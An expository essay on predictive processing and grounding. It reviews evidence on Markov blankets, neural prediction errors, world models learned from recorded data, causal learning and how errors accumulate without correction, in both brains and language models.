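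The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar and the cat, which are its causes, and the alarm, which is its effect. It also contains the power surge, because if the alarm has gone off, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely. The neighbour is outside the blanket because someone who already knows whether the alarm went off learns nothing more about movement from her call.

Friston and others apply the concept of a Markov blanket to organisms. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the world affects the organism's internal states, and active states, through which the internal states affect the world. Hohwy has used the blanket to define the boundary between the brain and everything that, on his view, the brain has to infer.

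Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this turns a tool for calculation into a physical thing, and that the tool puts the boundary in an unexpected place. A doctor's hammer can make neurons in a patient's spine fire, and so can a command from her brain. In a simple network of these causes, the hammer is related to the command as the power surge is to movement, so it belongs to the command's blanket. If blankets marked the edges of agents, the hammer would be part of the patient's interface with the world. A modeller could avoid this by adding the nerve that carries the signal from the tendon, and the nerve would then replace the hammer in the blanket. But the blanket's position then depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

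In a reply published with the article, Friston says that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object, and that he does use them to model the real boundaries of living things. He accepts that no blanket is privileged, but denies that this makes the choice of blanket arbitrary, since there can be many correct ways to divide a system. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, object to a sharp distinction between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries, and see a continuum between them.

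Friston's reply is a reasonable defence of the method. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the mathematics to determine where a mind ends, because several correct divisions can give different answers. Facchin, in a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, adds that nobody should win a debate about what is inside the mind by defining certain things as internal.

One could also draw a language model's Markov blanket in different places, such as around the network alone or around the network, its search tool and its user. If the user says that a bridge has closed, that remark is outside input in the first case and an internal event in the second. For correction, it matters whether the remark depends on the state of the bridge, and the choice of blanket doesn't change that.

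### Looking for errors in neurons

Brain recordings can test the claim that some neurons carry prediction errors, unlike claims about the position of a blanket. A common test is the oddball experiment, in which a listener hears a low tone 90 times in 100 and a high tone the other 10, in random order. The brain responds more strongly to the high tone, and the extra response could be a prediction error.

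The difference in response could also come from adaptation, in which neurons respond less after they have been active. The neurons that prefer the low tone have been firing repeatedly, so their responses have weakened, while those that prefer the high tone have had time to recover. The high tone would then produce a stronger response even if the brain predicted nothing.

Experimenters can partly separate adaptation from prediction error by playing ten different tones equally often. The high tone is as rare as in the original experiment, but it no longer violates a regular pattern. If the response is larger in the original experiment, rarity alone doesn't explain it. A cleverer design repeats a group of four low tones and a high one until the listener expects it, then occasionally plays five low tones. Adaptation should make the response to the fifth low tone weak, whereas a brain that had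 learned the pattern should respond strongly because a high tone was expected.

In an omission experiment, researchers leave out a tone that the listener expects. A neural response at that moment is harder to attribute to adaptation, since there was no sound for unadapted neurons to respond to. But activity that has been following a regular rhythm might continue for another beat, and even a response that does depend on expectation could be the prediction itself, with no separate error signal.

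According to Rao and colleagues, the experimental evidence for predictive coding is growing. Researchers have found neurons in visual and auditory cortex that appear to encode predictions or prediction errors, and similar signals in areas of the monkey brain that process faces. In one of the face studies, a large early response in higher areas was followed by reduced activity in lower ones, as one would expect if the higher areas had begun to predict the input. But feedback that reduced activity for some other reason, such as keeping responses within a useful range, could produce the same pattern.

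Reviews of this evidence have been cautious. According to Miłkowski and Litwin, Walsh and colleagues concluded in a 2020 review that there is no unequivocal neurophysiological evidence for or against the hierarchical theory. In their 2024 review, *The empirical status of predictive coding and active inference*, Hodson, Mehta and Smith found modest support for predictive coding, but noted that models without feedback could explain some of the positive results. They found that studies of active inference had mostly fitted it to people's behaviour, and few had formally compared it with rival theories.

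There are also doubts about whether the brain's wiring fits the theory. Some versions need one-to-one connections between the neurons that carry errors and those that carry estimates, but real connections in the cortex are more diffuse. In the basic theory, signals from higher areas suppress activity in lower ones, but in the brain they often strengthen it. Defenders reply to the second point that a higher area could suppress inhibitory neurons and so excite the rest. Miłkowski and Litwin regard such disputes as a good sign, because they show that the hierarchical theory's claims about the brain could turn out to be false.

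### Language models that predict brain activity

Another line of evidence comes from language models. In a typical experiment, people listen to stories in a brain scanner, and researchers give a language model the same words. They then look for a formula that converts the model's internal vectors into the recorded brain activity, and test it on a held-back story. These formulas predict brain activity surprisingly well. They have often worked better with models that are better at predicting the next word, which led some researchers to suggest that the brain is predicting the next word too.

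The argument involves two kinds of prediction, one by the researchers and one by the brain. The researchers use the model to predict a brain scan, which doesn't require the brain to predict anything. A formula based on the loudness of the story would also predict some activity in auditory cortex, but that wouldn't show that the brain's purpose is to calculate loudness.

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth offer a different explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* To predict text well, a model has to pick up many features of language, such as grammar, topic and word meanings. A brain has to represent much of the same information to understand a story, whether or not it predicts the next word. In their analyses, how well a representation predicted coming words was neither the only nor the best explanation for how well it matched the brain. Within a single language model,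 the representations that best predicted coming words matched the brain less well than others.

A defender of predictive processing could reply that brains predict meanings over longer stretches rather than exact words, so the representations that best predict the next word would be the wrong ones to compare with brains. This is possible, but it needs separate evidence, because the match between models and brains fits both explanations.

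The match also wouldn't settle much about grounding. If brains and language models represent sentences similarly, this is some evidence that text contains enough information to learn those representations, but it doesn't show what connects them to the things the sentences are about.

### What the grounding argument loses

The idea that feedback can correct an estimate doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. Navigation systems use Kalman filters to update a vehicle's estimated position, much as the earlier calculation updated the estimate of a room's temperature. Engineers know from statistics and control theory when this works, and that knowledge would hold even if neuroscientists found that no neuron carries a prediction error. A system that reports on changing conditions would still need new information about them.

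Pezzulo and his colleagues argue that acting tests a model. Their argument is also fairly safe, because an experiment can be informative no matter how the brain stores its result.

The claim that minimising prediction error is what minds fundamentally do has much weaker support. Without that claim, the fact that a language model computes no prediction errors while in use doesn't show that it lacks a mind's connection to the world. It might still lack that connection for another reason, such as having no needs or having learned only from text, but those arguments need support independent of the theory.

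A more general version of the theory doesn't save this argument. Miłkowski and Litwin describe that version as covering almost any system that corrects its output in response to errors, including Kalman filters and neural networks that learn from their errors. By that definition, language models in pretraining are predictive processors too. The hierarchical version could distinguish a brain from a language model, but it lacks decisive evidence, and evidence about brains can't show that every system must work as brains do.

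## What can be learned from recorded data alone

To test whether a system has to act to learn how its surroundings work, engineers can train a network on recordings alone and then look for a world model inside it. They have some reason to expect one, since even Pezzulo and colleagues accept that text contains regularities about "subtle aspects of physical and social reality", though they suspect that robots will need more.

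Most of these experiments use small artificial worlds, because researchers need to know the right answers. Accurate prediction alone is weak evidence, since a network might have memorised common sequences. Researchers therefore also try to read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. They may alter that activity to see whether the output changes to match, or test the network on situations its training data didn't cover.

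### A board that the network never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The network received only lists of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each square. The lists did not include the rules or specify which squares were neighbours.

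After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed all games with one of Othello's four possible opening moves from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a much smaller network that classifies each square as empty, black or white from the first network's activity. It misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with roughly 26 per cent when they probed an untrained network. To check that the first network used this information, they altered its activity so that the probe's output changed for one square. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the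 predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in a legal game.

The probe had to be fairly complex, which left some doubt about whether the network or the probe was working out the position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by finding that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than the disc's colour. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a simple linear probe can detect this with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

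So a network can infer a simple world from a record of other players' moves, but how well it does so depends on the record. Li and colleagues also trained a network on tournament games, and about 5 per cent of its predictions were illegal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) forced unexpected moves on both networks. The one trained on random games remained nearly perfect, while the one trained on tournament games failed immediately. This may be because there were far fewer tournament games, but experts also avoid most of the positions that the rules allow.

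Chess shows a similar pattern. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained several kinds of network on ten million human games, supplying the full position after every move, so the networks didn't have to discover that there was a board. On new human games, the largest networks gave the exact position at least 99.95 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was between 96.6 and 99.0 per cent on random legal games of the same length, and the best reached only about 80 per cent on longer random games. The rules were the same throughout, so the networks must have relied partly on regularities in how people play.

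### A map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence against world models in passively trained networks comes from networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues wrote each route as a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "south-west", and trained networks to predict the next direction. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, and others from random walks through the streets.

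By the usual measures, the networks did extremely well. Nearly all the next turns they predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination can be continued in the same ways. But the network trained on shortest routes gave such pairs the same continuations only about 10 per cent of the time, and the one trained on random walks did so about half the time.

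Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. Occasional errors couldn't account for this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan.

Detours exposed the problem in practice. When the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, only 66 per cent of the shortest-route network's trips remained valid. When they replaced one turn in ten, 6 per cent did. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and at the lower rate about a third of trips that long would include at least one detour (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). About a third of the trips failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make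 most trips invalid. The random-walk network was much more robust, and about half of its trips remained valid even when the researchers replaced three turns in four.

Later work has changed the interpretation of these results. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that networks with more layers did substantially better. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then found an accurate map inside the original study's random-walk network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could use the network's activity to tell, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They could also "teleport" the taxi to a new corner by editing that activity. In a sample of 200 such edits, the network chose the right move from the new corner 93 per cent of the time, compared with never when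 the activity was left unedited.

The network made mistakes because it sometimes lost track of its position on the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the correct intersection weakens, a similar one can replace it. This happened mostly on long trips. The test trips typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with about nine in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the proportion of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

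Beckmann and colleagues didn't find good maps in every network. By the same standard, they could identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17 per cent in one trained on routes that were shortest after small changes to the street lengths. The second network was as large as the random-walk network but had seen a third as many routes, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, they conclude that the data probably mattered most.

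None of these networks chose its own routes, but the random walks gave a network a variety of routes, including wrong turnings, similar to what an animal sees when it explores a city. Much of the advantage of acting may therefore come from the data it produces, which someone else can collect and pass on. This fits Pezzulo and colleagues' suggestion that active and passive learning may converge in domains such as space.

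### Predicting orbits without gravity

Even varied data can leave a network with an unexpected world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula was nonsensical, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. For one sample, it left out the distance between the planet and the sun. A simpler system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

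*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the data was represented. The earlier study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small errors to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle its own inaccuracies.

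What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the previous 100, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. With just two, its activity encoded the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's speed and direction, but not the shape of its orbit.

Both networks learned passively, so passivity can't explain why only one learned Newton's force. The ellipse was also a better basis for prediction than the force, because errors affected it less over long periods. Training for accurate prediction did not favor forces, even though they would be more useful for a new problem, such as working out what happens when a comet passes close to a planet. Johannes Kepler found his ellipses in much the same way, by studying records that Tycho Brahe had collected.

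Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. When they trained one further to report the whole board, it often reported a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They suspected that such networks group situations by what can happen next and ignore other differences. Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the taxi network too, but that network also had an accurate map. The grouping made the network more reliable, since mistaking one corner for another does no immediate harm if both allow the same turns.

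### What watching cannot settle

More data doesn't always settle what causes what. Suppose the girl who wondered whether the hall light brought her father home watches for 100 evenings. On 45 of them he is home and the light is on, and on 45 he is out and the light is off. On 5 he is home with the light off, and on 5 he is out with the light on.

A man may be home half the time and usually switch the light on when he is, so that the light is on for 90 per cent of the evenings when he is home and 10 per cent of those when he is out. Or the light may come on half the time and usually attract him, so that he is home on 90 per cent of the evenings when it is on and 10 per cent of those when it is off. Both explanations predict the same frequencies for the four combinations of home or out and light on or off, so watching for another thousand evenings wouldn't help an observer choose between them.

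She can test whether he causes the light or the light attracts him by switching it on herself, on evenings picked at random. He will be home on about half of those evenings if he causes the light, and on about nine in ten if it attracts him. Observation is sometimes more informative than it is here, because the order of events can help, and so can patterns among three or more variables. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that observation is generally not enough to identify causes.

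Text can give a language model more than correlations, because people write about the experiments they do. If the girl writes in her diary that she switched on the light ten times and her father came home no more often than usual, anyone who reads it has the result of an experiment. Lampinen and colleagues point out that data from an experiment don't become observational when someone reads about them in a scientific paper.

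A system trained only on recorded data can also learn how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues built a small world with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as high as possible. They trained a network to imitate records of the program's actions. In the training records D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the tests D was the main influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, found the connection and used it to get close to the maximum reward.

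In another test, Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object would earn a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. When the answer was the third feature, Chinchilla could still run suitable experiments and find it, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

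These worlds were simple, and the training records or examples came from experts who experimented well. Lampinen and colleagues still expect active training to produce more robust strategies. The network also had to intervene during the test, since observing the new world wasn't enough. It had learned from records how to discover causes, but it needed feedback from the new world to find out which causes operated there.

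### The carried kittens

The classic evidence that animals need to act comes from an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For a few hours a day, one kitten walked around inside a patterned drum, and its movements pulled the other along in a small gondola, so that both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The carried kittens did not, though they caught up after about two days of moving around freely in the light.

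The two kittens received different data. When the walking kitten moved its legs, the scene changed to match, whereas the carried kitten's leg movements had no consistent effect on what it saw. A recording of the walking kitten's motor commands and sensations would contain the connection between movement and sight that the carried kitten missed. The imagined S-model learned from recordings of this kind. Attention may have mattered too, since Richard Walk and his colleagues later reported that kittens that couldn't walk around learned to avoid the drop if they had toy cars to watch.

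One experiment comes closer to holding the information constant. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a machine and four objects, some of which could switch it on. A third of the adults chose which objects to put on the machine. Another third each watched one of these explorers' tests and results. In the harder version, where the machine worked only when all the right objects were on it together, 69 per cent of the explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of the observers.

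The rest of the participants proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12 per cent of them succeeded in the harder version. Random guessing would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, since there are 16 possible sets of objects. Planning an experiment seems to help little without seeing its result, and seeing the result of a different test may confuse people.

Acting therefore helps people learn even when observers receive the same evidence, probably because explorers can test whatever puzzles them at that moment. But many observers still found the answer. A network can also make up for inefficient learning by processing far more records than any person could.

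Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the explorers' task. In the harder version, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of 51 human explorers. The weakest model succeeded once. GPT-5's result shows that a language model can experiment well on a small problem, but GPT-5 did not learn from passive training alone.

### Colours, places and muscles

Ordinary text is less tidy than a list of moves, but it preserves a lot of information about how things look and where they are. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, arranged its vectors for colour words in a way that resembled a standard three-dimensional colour space. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick later gave language models a few examples that connected words to colours or to directions on a grid. The larger models could then place other words correctly. These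 models seem to have learned from text how the words were related, so a few examples connecting words to the world helped them place the rest.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used a linear probe to read the approximate latitude and longitude of thousands of places from the activity of Llama 2, which had learned only from text. This shows that the information was there, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses a map, because a probe can also find information that plays no part in producing the answers. The edits to the Othello and taxi networks are more convincing evidence that a network uses the information it contains.

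People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour largely from what others say. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked some of them to judge how similar various colours were, and their answers formed something close to the usual colour wheel. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that blind people agreed less than sighted people about the colours of particular things, but understood just as well why things have the colours they do. They expected two bananas to be the same colour, but not necessarily two cars, and they reasoned the same way about invented objects.

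The success of blind listeners shows that someone can learn a great deal about a property without perceiving it. But as Harnad's argument about them implies, it doesn't show that language would have been enough without their other senses.

In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues found a limit to what models learn from recorded data. They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The models' ratings matched people's well on qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. They matched less well on how strongly people experience that meaning through each sense, and least well on how much it involves parts of the body such as the feet or hands. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on qualities related to vision.

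These models are now old, and many newer ones are also trained on images and sound, but that doesn't undermine a finding about what text leaves out. However, the ratings measure knowledge of human experience rather than of the world as a whole. A model could incorrectly rate how much people associate "pedal" with their feet and still accurately represent how a bicycle works.

### Inheriting other people's corrections

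A network can learn about the world from text because the people who wrote it had made predictions, been wrong and changed their minds. A recipe gives a baking time of 35 minutes because somebody's earlier cakes burned. Lyre (2024) argues in *Understanding AI* that large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world", and considers world models the strongest argument that language models are grounded. The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi has proposed a more detailed account of how this mirroring arises.

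According to the collective predictive coding hypothesis, a community works rather like a single brain. Each person has a private model that predicts their own sensations. The community's shared words help to predict everyone's sensations at once, and people adjust the words until the predictions are good. The language comes to reflect all the evidence, even though no individual has access to all of it.

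Taniguchi and his colleagues demonstrate this with a naming game. Suppose two people see an animal in the distance. One calls it a wolf, but the other thought it was a dog. The listener compares how probable her own view of the animal would be if it were a wolf and if it were a dog. If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, she accepts the new name with a probability of 0.3/0.6, or one half. If "wolf" had fitted her view better than "dog", she would always have accepted it. The players keep swapping roles and repeating this. In the long run, they use each name with the probability that Bayes' rule would give it based on both of their views, although neither can see the other's view.

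Taniguchi and his colleagues have extended the idea to language models. If language already contains the results of many people's prediction errors, then a model that learns to predict language inherits some of their corrections, much as someone who has never sailed can learn where the rocks are from charts marked by sailors who hit them. This would explain how passive training can produce a model of the world, even if somebody had to test that model by acting.

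The naming game is much simpler than real writing, though. Its players honestly compare each word with what they perceive, whereas people also repeat things because they are funny, flattering or profitable. We should therefore expect the inheritance to be most reliable for subjects such as baking, where many people get quick, clear feedback and have little reason to mislead. It should be less reliable for subjects such as the causes of a war, where mistakes are hard to detect and people may prefer a particular answer.

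A model also can't learn what nobody wrote down. Cooks can tell by touch when dough is ready, but few can describe the feeling exactly, and no document lists what is in a particular reader's kitchen. The model can't learn about corrections that people made after its training data ended. If everyone who wrote about a subject made the same mistake, the model will learn that mistake.

Inherited corrections also address the mistakes people made, which may not be the ones the model makes. The taxi network was most likely to get lost when it had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of the positions in its training data were like that, compared with 5.4 per cent in the tests, where its own wandering led it there.

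## How errors grow without correction

Once the taxi network had lost track of its position, nothing outside it could correct the error. Simple arithmetic shows how fast such errors can build up and how often they need outside correction.

### A walker in the fog

A woman walks along a straight road in thick fog and works out her position by counting steps. Her steps vary in length, and each adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The variances of independent errors add, so after 100 steps the variance is 100 and the typical error is its square root, 10 units. After 400 steps, the typical error is 20 units. The error grows more slowly than the distance because long steps partly cancel short ones. If every step were 0.1 units shorter than she believed, the errors would not cancel, and she would be off by 10 units after 100 steps and by 40 after 400.

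Now she switches on a satellite receiver whose readings have a standard deviation of 2, and therefore a variance of 4. A Kalman filter combines her step count with each reading according to their precisions, as the visitor combined her expectation with the thermometer. Let V be the variance of her estimate just after a reading. The next step raises it to V + 1. The next reading adds a precision of 1/4, so the variance becomes:

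new V = 1 ÷ [1/(V + 1) + 1/4] = 4(V + 1)/(V + 5)

If she starts from a known position, V is 0.8 after the first reading, 1.24 after the second and 1.44 after the third. It levels off when each reading removes as much uncertainty as a step adds. Setting the new V equal to the old one gives V² + V − 4 = 0, so V is about 1.56 and her typical error is about 1.25. This is smaller than the receiver's error alone, because her step count lets her combine each new reading with earlier ones.

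If she takes a reading only every tenth step, the variance rises to V + 10 before each correction. The same reasoning gives V² + 10V − 40 = 0, so V is about 3.06. Her typical error is about 1.75 just after a reading and grows to about 3.6 just before the next. Each reading now moves her estimate by 77 per cent of the prediction error, up from 39 per cent when she took one at every step. Her typical error still stays bounded however far she walks.

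Suppose she sits down on a bench. Her position no longer changes, so each new reading improves the estimate, and after 100 readings its variance is 4/100 and the typical error is 0.2. If the receiver then breaks, the error stays at 0.2 for as long as she sits there, because an estimate of a fixed quantity doesn't get worse without new readings.

Most things people want to know about fall between the walk and the bench. If the walker can tolerate a typical error of 5, she needs a reading about every 21 steps. If her steps varied half as much, she could go 86 steps between readings, because the variance would build up a quarter as fast. How often she needs a reading depends on how unpredictably the target changes, not how fast it moves. Planets move very fast, but astronomers can predict their positions years ahead.

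### Mice and walls

Animals also keep track of their position by adding up their own movements, and grid cells seem to take part in this. In *Environmental Boundaries as an Error Correction Mechanism for Grid Cells*, Hardcastle, Ganguli and Giocomo (2015) looked for the walker's growing error in recordings from mice exploring a square box one metre across. Each grid cell usually fires at certain spots, so they measured how far from the centre of the nearest spot the cell fired.

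When the mouse spent more than a minute away from the walls, this distance averaged 1.12 times the radius of a spot in the first 20 seconds and 1.29 times the radius in the last 20. The error grew by roughly 0.01 centimetres a second. At that rate, the map would shift by 9 centimetres, the radius of a typical spot, in about 15 minutes.

Encountering the north or south wall reduced the map's error along the north–south axis, and encountering the east or west wall reduced it along the east–west axis. This would be expected if a wall works like a position reading, since a mouse near a long, straight north wall can judge how far north it is but not how far east. The mouse didn't need to touch the wall, and pausing in the open didn't reduce the error.

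Familiarity with the box didn't help either. Half of the recordings came from mice that had been in the box at least 28 times, and their errors grew about as fast as those of less experienced mice. They had learned a map of the box through past correction, but they still needed current input to know where they were on it.

Hardcastle and colleagues suspect that border cells, which fire near walls, correct the errors. When they added such cells to a computer model of the grid network, the model's drift and recovery matched the recordings. They didn't switch border cells off, though, so their data can't show that these cells are responsible. *Dynamic self-organized error-correction of grid cells by border cells* (2018) describes how an animal could learn the connections needed for this correction while exploring.

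A correction can also introduce error. *Environmental deformations dynamically shift the grid cell spatial metric* considers experiments that change the shape of a familiar enclosure. The walls then give conflicting information about the animal's position, so its map should shift according to which wall it met last.

### Learning from someone who never goes wrong

The walker's errors add up without making later steps worse, but in imitation learning one mistake can make another more likely. Engineers record an expert, such as a driver, and train a network to do what the expert did in each situation. The expert stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from the edge. If the network drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation that was rare in its training data, and is more likely to make another mistake.

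Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the journey's length. Suppose the network errs with a probability of 0.001 per step while it is in situations the expert would have reached, and never recovers once it has erred. On average, it will spend about 5 steps in error over a journey of 100 steps and about 19 over 200, because an early mistake spoils more of a longer journey. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2, and growth would be linear.

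*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The network drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labeled situations to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat. The network learns to recover from its own mistakes, which the taxi network was not trained to do.

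DAgger makes the growth linear only if mistakes are recoverable. The extra loss is at most u × T × ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations the network itself reaches, and u is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a car near the edge of an ordinary road, u may be equivalent to only a few steps of loss. If the road runs along a cliff, one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, so u can grow in proportion to T and the growth becomes quadratic again.

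Passive training may also do better than this worst case suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitation with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to pretrain language models. The earlier calculation assumed a fixed error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues asked what a network can achieve after a given number of complete demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the network uses one set of weights throughout, the total harm from its mistakes need grow only linearly with length, even without the expert's help during training.

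Foster and colleagues' result assumes that some setting of the network's weights would reproduce the expert exactly. When the expert acts partly at random, as writers seem to, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, but can be avoided if mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments with simulated walking and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitation worse relative to the rewards available. The results for language were similar but less clear-cut. They still expect live correction to help in practice, for reasons their theory doesn't fully capture.

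### Does every token risk the whole text?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used a simpler argument to conclude that language models of the usual kind are doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the text off course, a text of n tokens stays on course with a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that probability is about 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 for 5,000.

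The arithmetic is right, but it gives the probability that no error has occurred anywhere, which equals the probability of a good answer only if errors can never be corrected. Suppose a model goes off course with a probability of 0.001 at each token and then corrects the error with a probability of 0.05 at each later token. In the long run, it is off course 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2 per cent, of the time, and this share doesn't increase with the length of the text. The agents that now complete long programming tasks make plenty of mistakes along the way and fix many of them.

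In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) challenge the argument in another way. They cite a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and argue that these few, such as a factual claim or the word "not", carry most of the risk. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 risky ones, each with an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of getting all 90 right is about 0.91. But if the share of risky tokens stays at 9 per cent as the text grows, the decay is still exponential and takes about eleven times as long. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. They admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together.

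They also point out that errors in reasoning often differ from one attempt to the next. If a model solves a problem correctly 70 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent, the majority answer from five attempts will be right at least 84 per cent of the time. Such voting raised one older model's score on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. Voting doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt tends to go wrong in the same way.

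A model can repair some errors without outside help, but not others. It can discover by redoing a calculation that 17 × 24 is 408 and not the 418 it wrote earlier, but it can't discover by rereading its text that a bridge closed last week. These are examples of what Kiefer and Hohwy call internal and external misrepresentation.

Models don't always correct their errors, even when they need no outside information to do so. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when someone else appears to have made it, but miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it. A corrected mistake also stays in the text and can still influence what follows. *Shattering the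 Autoregressive Curse* (2026) therefore proposes generating and correcting text in segments, so that an early error need not spread through the rest of the reasoning.

### Taking one's own guess as evidence

A model may fail to question its own output because the text in its training data usually came from someone who knew more than the model did. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that the opened box contains the prize.

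Now the network has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. Suppose it picks box 1 at random. If it then treats this choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's choice, it will assign a probability of 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The delusion can persist even against contrary evidence. In another of their examples, the network imitates an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the network pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But if the network also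 counts its own pull as an expert's, it multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they end up double what they were before the pull. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, a network that reasoned like this pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times and arm 1 was the best.

Language models can go wrong in the same way. For example, a model might guess "1987" when the right date is 1989. If it learned only to continue documents, it will treat its guess as good evidence of the date, as if a historian had written it, even though the guess is no evidence at all. It may then explain why 1987 was a suitable year.

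A system that treats its own estimates as observations can become overconfident. Suppose the walker in the fog has a broken satellite receiver, so she writes down her estimated position after each step and treats the note as a satellite reading. The note always matches her estimate, so her prediction error is always zero. She calculates that her typical position error has settled at 1.25, but after 100 steps it is actually 10.

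Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the system's own outputs as interventions. An intervention is a change made from outside the normal chain of causes, so the system can learn from it about what happens afterwards but not about what was already true. In the boxes example, the system learns where the prize is only from what is inside the box, not from its own choice, so the probability stays at one half until the box is open. With the slot machine, networks that treated their pulls as interventions tried more arms and had mostly settled on the best one by the end of all three simulations shown.

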